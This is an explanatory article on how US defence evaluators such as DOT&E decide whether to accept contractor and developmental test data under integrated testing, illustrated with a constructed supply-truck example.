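# Integrated weapons testing and how independent evaluators decide whether to accept contractor test data

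## Who tests American weapons and who judges the results

In American defence procurement, integrated testing means planning tests so that the same data can serve the company that builds a weapon, the government engineers who follow its development, and the independent evaluators who judge whether it works in combat. This reduces the number of tests needed, but it also means that some of the evidence comes from a company with a financial interest in the verdict. The evaluators therefore accept such data only under certain conditions, which are hard to understand without knowing who handles a new system, in what order, and who reports to whom.

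### From the factory to the Pentagon

The contractor that designs and builds a system is the first to test it, usually to check its own design or to show that the product meets the contract's specifications. Testing starts on components, long before a complete vehicle or aircraft exists, so the contractor often has years of data before any independent evaluator sees the finished system.

The programme manager is the government official who buys the system and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDI 5000.98, 2024) contains the current rules for the manager's role in operational testing. The manager sets up the testers' working group, finds money and time for tests, maintains the shared test data and tracks the faults found. Programme managers work for the government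 but are hardly neutral, because a bad result late in development hurts the programme's schedule and budget as much as it hurts the contractor.

Government developmental testers work alongside the programme manager and check whether the system meets its technical specifications. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy for the largest programmes on the developmental oversight list. For the others on the list, the Under Secretary independently analyses the plans and data, and advises the official who decides whether the programme moves on.

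The operational test agencies plan and run operational tests, in which troops use the system under realistic combat conditions. Each agency reports directly to the chief of its service, so the programme manager has no authority over it. The agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity, and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The Navy's force is its only independent operational test command, and its evaluations also support Marine Corps programmes, according to *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, a notice from DVIDS, the military's own news service.

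The last evaluator is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office has the same name. The services' agencies run the operational tests. DOT&E keeps a list of programmes it oversees, approves their operational test plans, and reports on the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. For each system on the list, the service's agency and DOT&E analyse the available data independently of each other.

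### The specification and the mission

Suppose the Army orders a supply truck, and the contract requires it to carry eight tonnes, climb a 30 per cent slope with that load and travel 500 kilometres on one tank. The developmental question is whether the truck can do these things, which testers can answer with a test track, a competent driver and a fuel gauge. The operational question is whether a transport company with forty such trucks can get ammunition to a brigade before dawn, over broken roads, with its own mechanics and only the spare parts it carries, while an enemy jams its radios.

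The answers can differ. This hypothetical truck could meet its full specification and still leave the brigade short of ammunition, for instance if changing a fuel filter takes a tool that only the factory has. It could also fall 20 kilometres short of its required range and still do the job well if no supply run is longer than 200 kilometres.

Operational evaluators judge a system under two main headings. The first is operational effectiveness, which the Department of Defense defines as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out and support its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments. In such environments, the enemy interferes, other users crowd the radio spectrum, and regulations limit the frequencies and airspace the unit may use. Because effectiveness depends on whether the unit succeeds, poor training or a fault in other equipment can lead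 to a poor result even if the new system performs as designed. The evaluators must also give equal consideration to survivability and lethality where these apply.

Operational suitability is the degree to which a system "can be placed and sustained satisfactorily in field use". It includes reliability, availability, maintenance, transport, safety, supply, manuals and training. For the constructed truck, effectiveness largely means delivering ammunition, while suitability covers how often the trucks break down, how long soldiers need to repair them and whether soldiers can use the manual at night in the rain. The two categories overlap, because a truck that is always under repair can't deliver ammunition.

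An operational test must use typical military operators with the training a real unit would get, and it must take place in conditions that resemble combat. The system must also be production-representative, meaning the manufacturer has built it with the parts, software and processes intended for the version troops will receive. A contractor's test can be honest and technically excellent without meeting any of these requirements, because none of them is needed to find out, for example, whether an axle meets its design load.

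### What Congress requires

Congress made the final judge of weapons tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independent by law. Under section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President chooses the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, without regard to party and solely on fitness for the post. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, the Director may advise on developmental testing but may not run it, and the military departments must report their test results to the Director and open their records and data.

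The law also requires a dedicated operational test. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches made before full-rate manufacture, until it has completed its initial operational test and evaluation. The Director must approve the test plan, including its funding, in writing before the test can begin. Afterwards the Director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the tested items are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense and the defense committees of Congress must receive that report before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full-rate production. Congress must receive the report with the same form and content as the Secretary did, though the Secretary may attach comments.

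The funding is less independent, because each programme pays for its own operational test and may be tempted to underfund it. Two other provisions in the section make that harder. The Director approves the level of funding as part of the test plan and, for major programmes, also decides how many articles the government buys for testing.

Section 4171, which was numbered 2399 until 2022 and still appears under that number in older guidance, also limits the contractor's role. For a major programme, no employee of the company that makes the system may take part in conducting the required operational test, except to do work that the Pentagon plans to have contractor staff do in combat, in operating, maintaining or supporting the system. A company that has helped to develop, produce or test a system may not take part in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating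 results in the operational test, unless its only involvement was testing for the federal government. The Director may not hire such a company for advice on testing that system without a written waiver, which the Pentagon's Inspector General then reviews. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, an unofficial 2026 release of the text, still contains these restrictions. In the constructed case, the manufacturer's mechanics may repair trucks during the operational test only if the Army plans to have them do that work in combat.

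All these restrictions concern people and criteria. Section 4171 does not ban the use of data from the contractor's own earlier tests. However, an operational assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the required test. A field test is compulsory, but evaluators have wide latitude to supplement their own data with the contractor's. Congress has left the terms to Pentagon policy and the evaluators' judgement.

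The legal requirements cover major programmes, but the Pentagon now buys a good deal through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that bypasses some of the usual steps. DoDI 5000.98 provides for an operational demonstration on that route. If the system is to go straight into service, testers must plan the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. But in February 2026 DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The article describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress. DOT&E staff told the auditors that the services could use the faster routes to avoid testing that the law requires.

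DOT&E has also lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reduction from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, Military Times reported. The office-by-office figures in GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), total 89 posts for that month, so the starting figure is uncertain, but they show the same low of 30 and a recovery to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. GAO concluded that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, and noted that a work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. At the end of August 2026, Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon was ending its public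 reports on weapons testing. The Director's legal duty to report to Congress is separate, but outsiders will find it harder to learn what the evaluators concluded.

### Two definitions of integrated testing

The Pentagon has defined integrated testing at least twice, with different emphases. DOT&E's *Integrated Testing*, a guidance note for people who write test plans, reproduces the definition that DOT&E and the Pentagon's acquisition office issued jointly in April 2008: "collaborative planning and collaborative execution of test phases and events to provide shared data". The shared data is meant to support independent analysis, evaluation and reporting by all stakeholders, particularly developmental testers (contractor and government) and operational testers.

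DoDI 5000.98, from December 2024, defines integrated events as those that let the programme manager, the operational test agencies and the live-fire testers use contractor and developmental tests to generate data for operational or live-fire objectives. (Live-fire testers measure survivability and lethality by firing at a system or with it.) The events must preserve the test's primary contractor or developmental objective.

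Under the 2008 definition, the parties plan an event together and each get what they need from it, whereas the operational tester under the 2024 instruction is closer to a participant in someone else's test. The difference is limited, because the 2024 instruction also calls for early joint planning, but it matters when two purposes conflict. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical truck runs it for 10,000 kilometres with a fixed load to measure axle wear. The Army's test agency could ask for soldiers to drive some of the distance and for a record of every breakdown. But if varying the load from day to day would spoil the axle measurement, the agency could not insist on it, however realistic it would be, and would need a separate test.

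Under both definitions, the parties share the data but judge it separately. The 2008 definition included independent analysis. The 2024 instruction covers it outside the definition, by requiring the operational test agency and DOT&E staff each to analyse the data independently. A dedicated test is also still required. DOT&E cites its November 2009 position that integrated testing will never remove the need for one, and under the 2024 rules the initial operational test must cover every operational requirement that the integrated events left open.

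The 2024 wording may soon change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. It wants to use data from a programme's whole life, including contractor testing, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate, the traditional contractor, developmental, and operational test silos". GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had also recommended revisions. According to a March 2026 update on those recommendations, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering planned to finish revising the department-wide test policy with DOT&E by the end of the year.

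There was no sign of a replacement for DoDI 5000.98 by the summer of 2026. In June, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed the instruction with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no later change. In July, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presented it as current policy. Anyone applying its detailed conditions late in 2026 should check for a new version first. A new instruction could loosen or tighten the terms on which evaluators take contractor data, but only Congress can change the requirement for a dedicated operational test and the limits on the contractor's part in it, because both are in statute.

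## Why the Pentagon has pushed to combine tests since the 2000s

The Pentagon traditionally runs contractor, developmental and operational tests in sequence, so soldiers test a system only when it is nearly finished. This avoids giving them equipment too incomplete for a useful test, such as a truck with unfinished brakes. But it also leads later teams to repeat events that earlier teams have already run, and typical soldiers don't use the system until its design has settled and production has begun.

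Suppose the example truck has the fault mentioned earlier, a fuel filter that only a factory tool can remove. During the contractor's endurance run, factory mechanics change the filters and notice no problem. Government engineers then drive a similar distance to check the contractor's figures, with the same mechanics on hand. No soldier tries to change a filter until the operational test, perhaps two years later, when the Army already owns several dozen trucks. If a few soldiers had serviced trucks during the contractor's run, they would have found the fault within days, and the government might have been able to shorten its own run.

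Real programmes have had similar surprises. Ernest Seglie, then science adviser to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, described several in *Enhancing Operational Realism in Test & Evaluation* (2008). A machine gun on the Stryker Mobile Gun System seemed to work in tests before deployment, but its boresight, the alignment of barrel and sight, failed when troops fired it in training. The SINCGARS radio had no handle, so soldiers in its first operational test picked it up by the antenna, which broke, and testers had to stop the test. Charles McQueary, the director at the time, wanted operational testing to be "a time of confirmation, not discovery".

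In one of Seglie's cases, the final operational test missed a fault too. On the MH-60S helicopter, the blast from a Hellfire missile swung a door gun around and drove its barrel through the fuselage. This happened in training, after the operational test was over.

### A mandate before a definition

Contractors and government testers have run some tests together since the 1970s, according to *Erasing the Line with Title 10* (Wilson, Mosser-Kerner and Wissink, 2010), a presentation by two industry engineers and a Pentagon official. By the 2000s, Pentagon rules told programme managers to combine their testing into an "efficient continuum", without explaining what that meant. *NDIA Systems Engineering Division Meeting* (Baldwin, 2008), a Pentagon briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), described integrated testing as "mandated by policy but not well defined" and reported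 that the services had asked for a definition.

Operational testers also had a substantive reason to ignore earlier results. Pentagon slides from an October 2007 conference (NDIA, 2007) described developmental data as typically irrelevant to a system's operational readiness. Developmental tests focused on technical parameters and on one system at a time, whereas a unit in combat uses many systems together.

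On 22 December 2007 McQueary and John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, issued new policy in a memorandum that Seglie's article reprints. It required developmental and operational testing to be "integrated and seamless throughout the system life cycle", and evaluations to take into account "all available and relevant data and information from contractor and government sources". Programme managers had to report developmental results at the decision points before full-scale development and initial production, and evaluators had to compare each new system with what the forces already had. The memorandum did not change the operational evaluators' legal role. It also did not define which data were relevant, so an evaluator who distrusted a contractor's test could still decline to use the results.

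The Pentagon adopted the policy after about half of the programmes that had completed initial operational testing since 2000 had failed on effectiveness, suitability or both. In the summer of 2007 it asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers, to find out why. The resulting report on developmental testing (Defense Science Board, 2008) only partly supports the case for combining tests. The Board mainly blamed how the Pentagon set up its programmes, especially weak work on reliability during design, and warned that no amount of testing would compensate for that.

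It also blamed cuts in government staff. Between 1991 and 2007, the number of soldiers in the Army's developmental testing fell from 1,836 to 61. The Army made government developmental testing optional for each programme, and the Air Force increasingly let contractors conduct and control it. The interest in contractor data was therefore partly practical, because in many programmes the government was producing less developmental data of its own. Yet some contracts from the late 1990s lacked clauses giving the government access to the data contractors had recorded.

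The Board concluded that planning developmental and operational tests separately made programmes longer and more expensive. The planning stayed separate because many operational testers believed that only data from their own independent tests were acceptable, and because Pentagon rules barred the operational test agencies from using data from a combined test until DOT&E had approved the operational part of the plan. The Board called this extra approval a major impediment and wanted the agencies to decide for themselves which developmental data were operationally relevant. That would have saved time but removed a safeguard, because approving the plan in advance prevents both the evaluator and the programme office from picking out convenient results afterwards.

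The Board's other requests were less contentious. It asked the Pentagon to require joint planning, to write data access into contracts, and to decide, before awarding a contract, who would run which tests. It also wanted experienced operational personnel to support the developmental tests for the largest programmes.

In February 2008 the Pentagon set up a working group to carry out several of the recommendations. The official list *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE)* dates the memorandum with the joint definition of integrated testing to 25 April. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, an October briefing by Chris DiPetto (2008) of the Pentagon's developmental test office, treated the definition as settled but still listed a lack of guidance and the need for a change of culture as obstacles. The goal was a common set of contractor and government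 data for evaluations, with the initial operational test still separate. DiPetto called it "key" to establish and maintain the data's pedigree, meaning the record of the system's configuration, the test conditions and the handling behind each result. In December the Department of Defense (2008) announced a revised acquisition instruction that put integrated testing into every phase of development.

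Culture was partly a matter of incentives, which a definition of integrated testing doesn't change. In a report, the National Academies identified poor access to data as an obstacle and, perhaps more important, the lack of any reward for finding faults early and sharing the information. A contractor that volunteers a fault risks a dispute over who pays for the repair, and a programme manager who passes it on may put the next round of funding at risk.

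### What DOT&E would not give up

Michael Gilmore became Director in September 2009. Two months later, he gave his staff four priorities in DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Initiatives*: field new equipment rapidly, engage early to improve requirements, integrate the different kinds of testing, and improve suitability before the initial operational test. He accepted the main criticism of sequential testing, writing that early tests without operational realism fail to reveal faults that emerge only at the end of a programme, when repairs are expensive, slow and often impossible.

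His staff were to work with developmental testers and programme offices to include integrated testing in the test master plans. They also had to judge whether the early tests were realistic enough to show which factors affect a system's military value. The method, design of experiments, is a statistical way of choosing test conditions so that a limited number of runs shows the effect of each factor.

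In the truck example, testers might list five factors: load, road surface, temperature, darkness and the driver's experience. With two settings for each, testing every combination takes 2⁵, or 32, runs. If early tests show that temperature and darkness make no difference, three factors remain and the operational test needs only 2³, or eight, runs. This saves 24 runs without requiring the evaluator to accept any of the contractor's conclusions. But early tests can wrongly rule out a factor if their conditions differ from those in the field. Darkness may not affect a professional driver on a familiar track but may matter a good deal to a tired nineteen-year-old on an unmarked road.

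In its memorandum, DOT&E insisted on keeping a dedicated operational test to confirm that the system would work in combat. Early data could therefore shrink that test but not replace it.

This didn't satisfy the programme offices. Concern persisted that testers were adding undue requirements, excessive cost and extra time to programmes, and relations were tense. The programme offices had a point about duplication, since the Board had also found that separate planning added time. Even when a dedicated test is indispensable, some of the time spent on it may be unnecessary.

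### Does testing delay programmes?

The Pentagon tried to settle the dispute with two inquiries. Its top acquisition official commissioned an independent team to look into the complaints. Separately, DOT&E and the Pentagon's developmental test office reviewed recent programmes to see whether testing caused delay and added cost, and by how much. *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011), a memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of Defense signed by Gilmore and the acquisition chief Ashton Carter, summarised both inquiries.

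The independent team found no significant evidence that testers typically forced unplanned requirements, cost or time on programmes. DOT&E reviewed 40 programmes with significant delays. Testing itself contributed to the delays in seven, but was never the sole or a principal cause. In 37 programmes, problems found in testing caused delays, which were much longer than any caused by testing itself. At least four programmes had both kinds of delay. A review of 76 recent programmes put the cost of operational testing at about 1 per cent of total acquisition cost, excluding test infrastructure.

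These figures imply that integration can save only a limited amount by cutting duplicate tests. If the hypothetical truck programme costs $2 billion, operational testing at 1 per cent costs $20 million. Replacing half of that testing with contractor data would save about $10 million, or 0.5 per cent of the programme's cost. Savings in time are harder to estimate, because the memorandum does not give delays in days or months. But if testing itself played some part in only seven of 40 late programmes, removing duplicate events would have done little for most of the other 33. Finding faults earlier could save far more time, since 37 programmes were delayed by faults that testing revealed.

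The findings call for caution, partly because DOT&E had an interest in clearing testers of blame. However, the independent team, which answered to the official in charge of buying weapons, reached a similar conclusion. The reviewers also looked only at late programmes, which may differ from those that stayed on schedule. More important, they measured delay against the planned schedule. If a programme planned three endurance runs where one would do, and completed all three on time, the review would count no delay. Programme offices could therefore accept every number in the memorandum and still argue that duplication was adding months to their schedules. The 1 per cent figure also leaves out contractor and developmental testing, where some of the repetition occurs.

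The memorandum called for closer integration. It concluded that acquisition strategies and test plans were often poorly aligned, and that every strategy should centre on a workable plan for using developmental and operational tests together. It added that programmes needed enough flexibility in their budgets and contracts to respond to test results.

### The missing measurements

Advocates of integrated testing have promised savings more often than they have measured them. The executive summary of the Defense Science Board's 2008 report states that more emphasis on integrated testing "will result" in efficiency and lower programme costs. The same finding in the body of the report reads "can result", and neither version includes a figure.

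Wilson and colleagues asked whether integrated testing would save money and time. They answered that it would bring "cost avoidance and schedule containment", meaning that it would help testers stay within budgets and timetables that were already too tight. This is more modest than a promise of savings, and probably more realistic. In their best example, developmental testers had been firing a weapon according to a script. They adopted more realistic procedures, and the operational test agency added firings with an element of tactical surprise. The agency could then count the developmental firings in its own sample, which gave it more data for its confidence calculations. The programme needed fewer test assets and less range time, and saved "significant cost", but the presentation doesn't give the amount of money or time saved, or the number of firings. Two of the three authors worked for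 Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which stood to gain from wider use of contractor data, though the third was a government official.

The effects of discovering problems late are better documented. According to the Board's 2008 report, the V-22 tiltrotor programme extended its development by five years and spent more than $1 billion extra to resolve suitability problems. If earlier warning saved even a small part of that sum, the savings would cover the cost of sending many soldiers to contractor tests.

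But a warning helps only if the programme acts on it. The Board found that developmental tests frequently revealed reliability shortfalls, and that programmes often lacked the time or money to fix them before the operational test. Major suitability problems rarely delayed that test, even though the officials who certified a system as ready usually knew about them. In such cases, integrated testing would have given the programme office more evidence of problems it already knew about.

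### From 2024 to the present

In August 2024 the Board returned to the subject at Congress's request and found many of the same problems. Contractor, developmental and operational tests still ran one after another on major programmes, and teams handed over results inefficiently (Defense Science Board, 2024). Practice often fell short of the planners' slogan, "test once, use the data many times", typically because government test teams weren't ready or sufficiently involved when a test took place, or because the schedules of facilities, ranges and troops changed unexpectedly. Such schedule changes can disrupt combined testing even when policy requires operational testers to attend contractor tests.

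Beyond better coordination, the Board recommended continuous development and testing, with continuous assessment of the enemy's capabilities. It also wanted testers to keep learning from a system during training and operations. This was partly because years can pass between setting the requirements and the final operational test. By then the threat may have changed, and a system that meets every requirement may no longer suit the mission. Earlier operational involvement would catch some of these problems. The changing threat is also a reason to keep a test near the end, because an early trial can't include a threat that doesn't exist yet.

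The Board's example of fast development was Kessel Run, an Air Force software programme for air operations centres, where developmental and operational testers work inside the development effort. The programme delivered software about once a week on average, and new code was in use roughly eight hours after it was committed. The Board didn't compare Kessel Run with a similar programme that kept its testers apart, so these figures don't show how much integrated testing saved. Part of the speed also came from accepting risk, because Kessel Run routinely released software before testers had formally finished. That may be tolerable for software that isn't safety-critical and that engineers can correct the next day, but less so for a truck with a bad axle.

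Some recent hypersonic missile programmes compressed their testing instead of integrating it, and this did not make them faster. They skipped the gradual testing of components and subsystems and went straight to full-scale tests of complete missiles, most of which failed, according to the Board.

The Pentagon's leadership has since increased the pressure with the Acquisition Transformation Strategy of 2025, a plan to buy weapons faster. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E backed the strategy and promised to "prioritize integrated testing to optimize test resources, avoid redundancies". It repeated the argument from 2007 for ending the separation of contractor, developmental and operational testing, which is that shortfalls are much cheaper and easier to correct when testers find them early.

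Besides contractor and developmental test data, DOT&E now also wants to use data from maintenance in service, operational use of early product versions, and government certifications such as cybersecurity approvals. It also wants diagnostics built into software so that operational faults show up sooner. Much of this information comes from outside planned tests, so no evaluator has chosen the conditions or decided in advance what to record. DOT&E continues to advocate design of experiments and related statistical methods, partly to combine data from separate events.

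The language is stronger than Gilmore's. In 2009 DOT&E criticised the separation of developmental and operational testing but, in the same paragraph, defended the dedicated operational test. The 2026 proposal cannot remove that test, which the law requires, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on test events that other people run. DOT&E says the plan needs an "unprecedented level of collaboration" with the services and the developmental testers, and the office has to manage this with far fewer people than it had before the 2025 cuts.

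## Deciding which questions contractor and developmental data can answer

Evaluators decide separately, for each measure they will use to judge a system, whether data from someone else's test could be enough to determine it. These measures include the system's payload and the distance it covers between breakdowns. Evaluators don't accept or reject a contractor's test as a whole, because the same test can supply a good figure for one measure and a useless one for another.

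### The equal-validity rule

DOT&E's guidance on integrated testing says evaluators may accept data from a developmental test as it stands if the measure is equally valid under developmental and operational conditions. An evaluator can list what differs between the two settings (the driver, the road, the load, the weather, the mechanics, the enemy) and ask whether any of it would change the result. The length of a truck's cargo bed would be the same in both settings, but the time needed to change a wheel would differ because a factory mechanic on a concrete floor will work faster than a tired private in the mud.

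The usual candidates are therefore technical measures that need only simple validation. DOT&E reserved other measures for the dedicated operational test: capabilities that depend on the mission, functions tied to the concept of operations (the plan for how a unit will use the system), outcomes that depend on the scenario, and effects that appear only end to end or when several systems work together. Engineers can measure a radio's range over flat ground with two radios and a map. But testing the radio alone cannot establish whether a battalion will get its orders in time, because that also depends on the enemy's jamming, the relay stations and how many other people are talking.

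If a measure fails the rule, testers may still be able to share the event if they change its conditions. For example, they can have soldiers drive or replace a convenient target with a realistic one. DOT&E counted this as a separate route to integrated testing, and it suits measures that depend on conditions the testers can reproduce. It takes more work, though, because operational testers have to make their requests before the event. They also may not get everything they ask for, since the current definition of integrated testing protects the event's original purpose.

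DOT&E also listed subjects on which integrated tests can be useful, including communications range, storage capacity, network backup, sensor performance and weapons accuracy. Some of these depend on conditions, as the boresight failure on the Stryker Mobile Gun System showed, so an evaluator shouldn't accept an accuracy figure just because accuracy is on the list.

The rule no longer has official force, because the Pentagon cancelled the guidebook containing DOT&E's guidance when it issued the manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). Under DoDI 5000.98, a Department of Defense instruction of the same date, operational testers write criteria for each programme before they start collecting integrated data. Those criteria still have to separate results that would hold in the field from results that wouldn't, and the old rule is a sensible place to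 start.

### Production-representative articles

Contractor data needs to come from a suitable truck as well as suitable test conditions. DOT&E required components and systems to be production-representative for their data to count in the operational evaluation. According to DOT&E's *Production Representative Test Articles*, the office considers the parts, software, manufacturing processes and assembly tools, and it expects the logistics system and maintenance manuals for the fielded version to be in place. The manuals matter because even with a production truck, a contractor could report a misleading repair time if its mechanics worked from memory.

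The test article need not be identical to the final product. The programme must give DOT&E details of any differences in how the manufacturer built it, and DOT&E decides whether they are acceptable. In one of DOT&E's hypothetical examples, a programme offers 15 "Gemini" missiles for the operational test. They are production missiles except for some extra wires in the guidance module. The wires fix a fault that testers found late, and the manufacturer will replace them in production. An evaluator might accept these missiles for measuring accuracy but distrust a vibration test, because a loose wire could fail where the final circuit would not.

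This condition rules out much of a contractor's data, because the earliest data come from prototypes. Components can qualify sooner than complete systems. For example, an axle from the production line can qualify even if the rest of the truck is still a prototype. Prototype data can still inform earlier decisions, since the operational test agencies may assess pre-production systems to give a preliminary view. Data that once qualified can also stop qualifying, and the Department of Defense requires testers to review accepted data if later hardware or software changes may have affected them.

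### A cargo hold and a remotely controlled destroyer

DOT&E's simplest example is the cargo and vehicle space on amphibious and non-combatant ships. The space doesn't change with the weather, the crew or the enemy, so a developmental test that measures it should be enough. Testers often take the figure from Marine Corps certification exercises or the Navy's in-service inspections. A developmental test may not be enough to show how fast marines can unload the ship, because that depends on the people and the sea.

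Defending a ship against cruise missiles depends on many conditions, yet DOT&E cited some developmental tests of ship self-defence as good examples of integrated testing. The Navy runs these tests on the Self-Defense Test Ship, a former Spruance-class destroyer that operators can control remotely. It has modern air-defence systems, with weapons and sensors representative of the fleet's. Aerial targets fly directly at the ship while civilian experts operate its combat system from elsewhere. In the most hazardous events, everyone leaves the ship, which tows a decoy barge, according to MarineLink's *NAVSEA's Self Defense Test Ship Returns To Sea*.

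The test would be less realistic with sailors aboard. In its fiscal year 2015 report, DOT&E explained that safety rules keep subsonic targets roughly 1.5 nautical miles from a crewed ship and supersonic targets roughly 5. The targets must also fly to one side of the ship instead of straight at it. The Navy tightened the rules after an accident in November 2013 involving a target and the cruiser USS Chancellorsville. Such restrictions ruled out crewed testing of eight of the nine missile scenarios that the Navy had specified for one upgrade of its Aegis combat system.

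The developmental test is acceptable because it reproduces the conditions that most affect the result. DOT&E's guidance required the targets to represent real anti-ship missiles and fly as those missiles would. The test's weakness is that civilians operated the system, so the firings are good evidence of whether the radar, launcher and interceptor can stop a missile, but poor evidence of how a ship's own watch team would handle the attack.

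Live firings are also too expensive and dangerous to cover every threat. According to DOT&E, the Navy therefore uses a limited number of firings to validate a computer simulation, which it then uses to examine more threats and scenarios.

Results from the test ship apply only to the combat system it carries. By 2015 there was very little evidence of how the Evolved Seasparrow Missile, a medium-range weapon for ship self-defence, performed against supersonic targets when fired from Aegis ships. The available data came from a different combat system, which used a different guidance mode or different radars, and DOT&E would not accept them as showing how the missile would perform on Aegis destroyers. In May 2013 DOT&E had disapproved the test master plan for those destroyers' new radar because the proposed operational test did not adequately assess self-defence. It wanted an uncrewed test ship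 equipped with Aegis and the new radar. In 2015 it estimated that this would cost about $350 million, compared with more than $55 billion for the destroyers.

The existing test ship, the ex-Paul F. Foster, may not last. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes it as badly degraded after nearly 50 years of service, including as a test ship since 2006. It was last in dry dock in 2012. The Navy hasn't decided how to replace it. Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal year 2029, but operational test officials expected to need one well into the next decade.

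### Which results carry over

A National Research Council panel advised the Army on evaluating the Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles. In the National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, the panel concluded that evaluators could often combine suitability data from different tests fairly easily, because many suitability measures don't depend on the situation. As an example, it noted that if soldiers fit a Stryker into a C-130 aircraft, that is valid evidence that the vehicle fits, whether they do it in a training exercise or an operational test.

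Effectiveness and survivability usually depend on the situation. Training missions such as raids and perimeter defence differ from operational test missions in so many ways that evaluators can't easily combine the results. More often they supplement the operational test with simulation. Results from a contractor's test would presumably be even harder to combine, since the test may involve no mission at all. However, the panel was reasoning from the nature of the measures and couldn't check its argument against results, because the Army had not yet run the Stryker's operational test.

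Reliability is part of suitability, but developmental test results for reliability carry over to operational conditions less well than those for transportability. The panel noted that vehicles may fail more often in an operational test because the ground is rougher, the weather wetter or the driving worse. A driver who hits a kerb can ruin a wheel bearing that would otherwise have worn out slowly. In the panel's illustration, vehicles fail twice as often in the operational test as in the developmental one. Statistical methods can adjust for a consistent difference like this, but only if evaluators have data from both settings to estimate it.

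"Suitability" is therefore at best a rough guide to which questions contractor and developmental data can answer. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual also includes users' workload, situational awareness and trust in the system under suitability, and all three can change completely under fire.

### Linking the data to decisions

Whether data are good enough also depends on the decision officials have to make. An endurance run with prototypes may justify further development without justifying full-rate production. The Pentagon now requires test master plans to include an integrated decision support key, which links each decision to the data needed to make it. In practice, the key is a set of related tables covering requirements, measures, decisions and test events, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Model Based TEMP Workshop Summary*.

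The programme's test working group, which includes the operational test agency, fills in the key and updates it before each major decision. It must identify the data needed at every level, from a single component to several systems working together. The data need only support a preliminary judgement of effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality for interim decisions, but must support a final judgement for full-rate production.

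In the constructed truck programme, one row might link the decision to start low-rate production with the distance between failures, and list the contractor's endurance run as the data source. A later row would link the same measure with the decision to start full-rate production, but the data would come from soldiers driving production trucks. If the group can't name a source for the later row, it has found a gap while there is still time to add a test or change the contractor's.

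The group also carries out a risk-based level-of-test assessment to work out how much independent testing each decision needs and how much data evaluators can take from earlier tests. The Department of Defense lists nine example factors, including the system's complexity, the realism of the test environment, the adequacy of contractor and developmental testing, and the system's sensitivity to failure. It doesn't assign weights to them, so two competent groups could reach different answers about the same truck.

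The Pentagon's scheme for business systems, such as accounting software, is more definite. DAU's *Test & Evaluation* reproduces it from a 2010 DOT&E memorandum. The operational test agency rates each risk by its likelihood and by the harm it would do to the mission, and these ratings lead to one of three levels:

- **Level I**, for low risks such as minor software patches, relies mainly on data from integrated tests.
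- **Level II**, for moderate risks, adds an independent event in which typical users work in a realistic environment. Most of the data come from that event.
- **Level III**, for high risks, requires a dedicated operational test under a plan that DOT&E approves.

The most demanding level for any single risk applies to the whole capability, so a programme can't offset one serious risk with many trivial ones. When in doubt, the agency should rate the likelihood as high. The law requires a dedicated test for a major weapon programme, so a risk assessment can affect only the size and focus of that test.

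### Six measures of a constructed truck

For reliability, the hypothetical supply truck must average 1,000 miles (about 1,600 kilometres) between mission failures, meaning faults that stop it from completing its task. The table applies DOT&E's rule to six of the truck's measures. The rulings are also hypothetical and assume that the contractor tests production-representative trucks.

| Measure (constructed example) | Contractor and developmental data | Left for operational or live-fire testers |
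|---|---|---|
| Payload of eight tonnes | Acceptable | Nothing, unless the design changes |
| Fuel range of 500 kilometres | Acceptable with conditions | Fuel use on actual supply runs |
| 1,000 miles between mission failures | Acceptable with conditions | Failures in a unit that drives and repairs its own trucks |
| Crew workload | Not acceptable | Workload at night, in convoy and under threat |
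| Survival under attack | Not acceptable | Damage, casualties and recovery of a loaded truck |
| Convoy performance | Not acceptable | Delivery by the whole transport company |

Contractor data can show whether a truck's frame and axles carry their rated load, because the result doesn't depend on who is driving. The evaluator only has to check that the test truck had its armour, radios and spare wheels aboard, since every kilogram of equipment reduces the payload the truck can carry.

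Fuel range depends on speed, slope, load and the time the engine spends idling. A truck that covers 500 kilometres at a steady speed on a level track may run out of fuel much sooner in a convoy that keeps stopping. Evaluators can use the contractor's figure if the test drivers follow the truck's mission profile, the official estimate of how often the truck will do each kind of task in wartime. This is a small change to the test and needn't spoil the contractor's own measurements.

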